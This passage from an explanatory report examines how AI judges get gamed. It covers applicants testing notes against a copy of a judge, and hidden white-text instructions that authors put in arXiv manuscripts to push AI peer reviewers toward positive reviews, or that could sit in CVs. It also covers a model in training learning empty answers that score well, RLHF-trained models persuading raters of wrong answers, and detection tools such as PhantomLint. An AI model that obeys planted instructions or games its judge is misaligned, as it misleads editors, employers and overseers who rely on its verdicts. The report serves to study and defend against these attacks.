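An applicant who can test notes on a copy of the judge needs to submit only one that works, so even a low success rate can be useful. If each of 100 different notes has an independent 0.4% chance of reversing a particular verdict, the chance that at least one works is about 33%. At 2.3% each, it is about 90%. These figures are too high for real attempts, which would be less independent. If one note fails, similar ones probably will too.

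An AI model in training gets even more practice, because the judge scores its answers repeatedly. The model in Zhao's training run could arrive at its empty openings without access to the judge's criteria.

An employer can make applicants' practice less useful by training its own judge and keeping the starting model secret, but Raina's results show that a trick learned on one model can work on others. Using several very different judges should help more, because an applicant would have to find a trick that works on all of them.

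### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

An early real-world case occurred in academic peer review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identifies 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. The instructions ranged from a simple request for a positive review to a detailed framework for writing one. Some were in white text on a white page, so a person wouldn't notice them but an AI model reading the file would.

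The eighteen papers are a poor estimate of how common the practice was, even as a tiny fraction of the papers on arXiv, because authors could include an instruction in the version they sent to a journal and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Journals and conferences would need to search their own submissions to produce a better estimate.

Some people defended the hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. An author who only wanted to catch such reviewers could have asked for an unusual but harmless phrase in the review.

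It is also unclear how much the instructions helped. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a real one that asked the reviewer to be positive and not to mention weaknesses. The AI model mentioned weaknesses anyway, and it gave the paper a very high rating with or without the instruction. However, according to the literature review in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025), Collu and colleagues found that carefully written instructions could reliably change the tone of a review. The real manuscripts are therefore better evidence that authors will try to game AI reviewers than that they have succeeded.

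The same review describes PhantomLint, a tool that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. A mismatch suggests that the file contains hidden text. Running the tool on many files can take a lot of resources, and it would not catch an author who openly writes in a style that AI reviewers favour.

In 2025, Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. A ban removes authors' reason to hide instructions for AI reviewers in their papers only if all reviewers obey it. If some don't, editors may not know which reviews to check.

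Job applicants and online sellers can also game AI models that screen CVs or recommend products. An applicant could, for example, hide an instruction in a CV. But an applicant who lists relevant skills in plain words may just be helping the model find them, and a seller who gives a product's exact dimensions helps customers as well as the AI search tool.

To measure how much harm hidden instructions do, an employer could run the same CVs through its screening model with and without the suspicious text and see whether different people reach the interview. Counting the instructions would not measure this. To check whether subtler changes are gaming, the employer would have to compare the model's choices with how well people do the job.

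### How human and AI judges compare

AI judges can be very consistent. When Subramanian repeated 50 requests to five hosted decision models, the models gave the same verdict 96–100% of the time. Human judgements vary much more. Two of Wen's raters judged the same programs, and their judgements correlated at only 0.63. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the human figures include differences between people, while the AI figures compare each model with itself.

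A consistent judge is easier to use but also easier to game, because an agent can learn from each attempt what works. Human raters are less consistent, so the agent can't tell from a single rating whether a trick worked or the rater happened to be generous. RLHF removes much of this protection, because a reward model trained on thousands of ratings averages out the differences between raters but keeps the weaknesses they share.

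Practising on an AI judge also costs far less than practising on human raters. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each judgement in the reading task. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about 8 cents to judge 16 answers, or half a cent each. For $1,500, an agent could buy at most 1,000 judgements from people like Wen's raters, or about 290,000 from the model. The tasks differ, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

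A trick that works on one copy of an AI judge will usually work on every other copy with the same instructions. It may not work on a different model. In Subramanian's test, results ranged from 0% to 77.3% across models. People share weaknesses too. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of Wen's raters made more mistakes after the model was trained.

Adding human checks to an AI judge therefore helps more against some kinds of gaming than others. Anyone who read a few of the constant program's answers would have seen that they were useless. But a person with three minutes to check a persuasive wrong answer may well approve it, as Wen's raters often did. Finding the mistake would take more time or an independent test.
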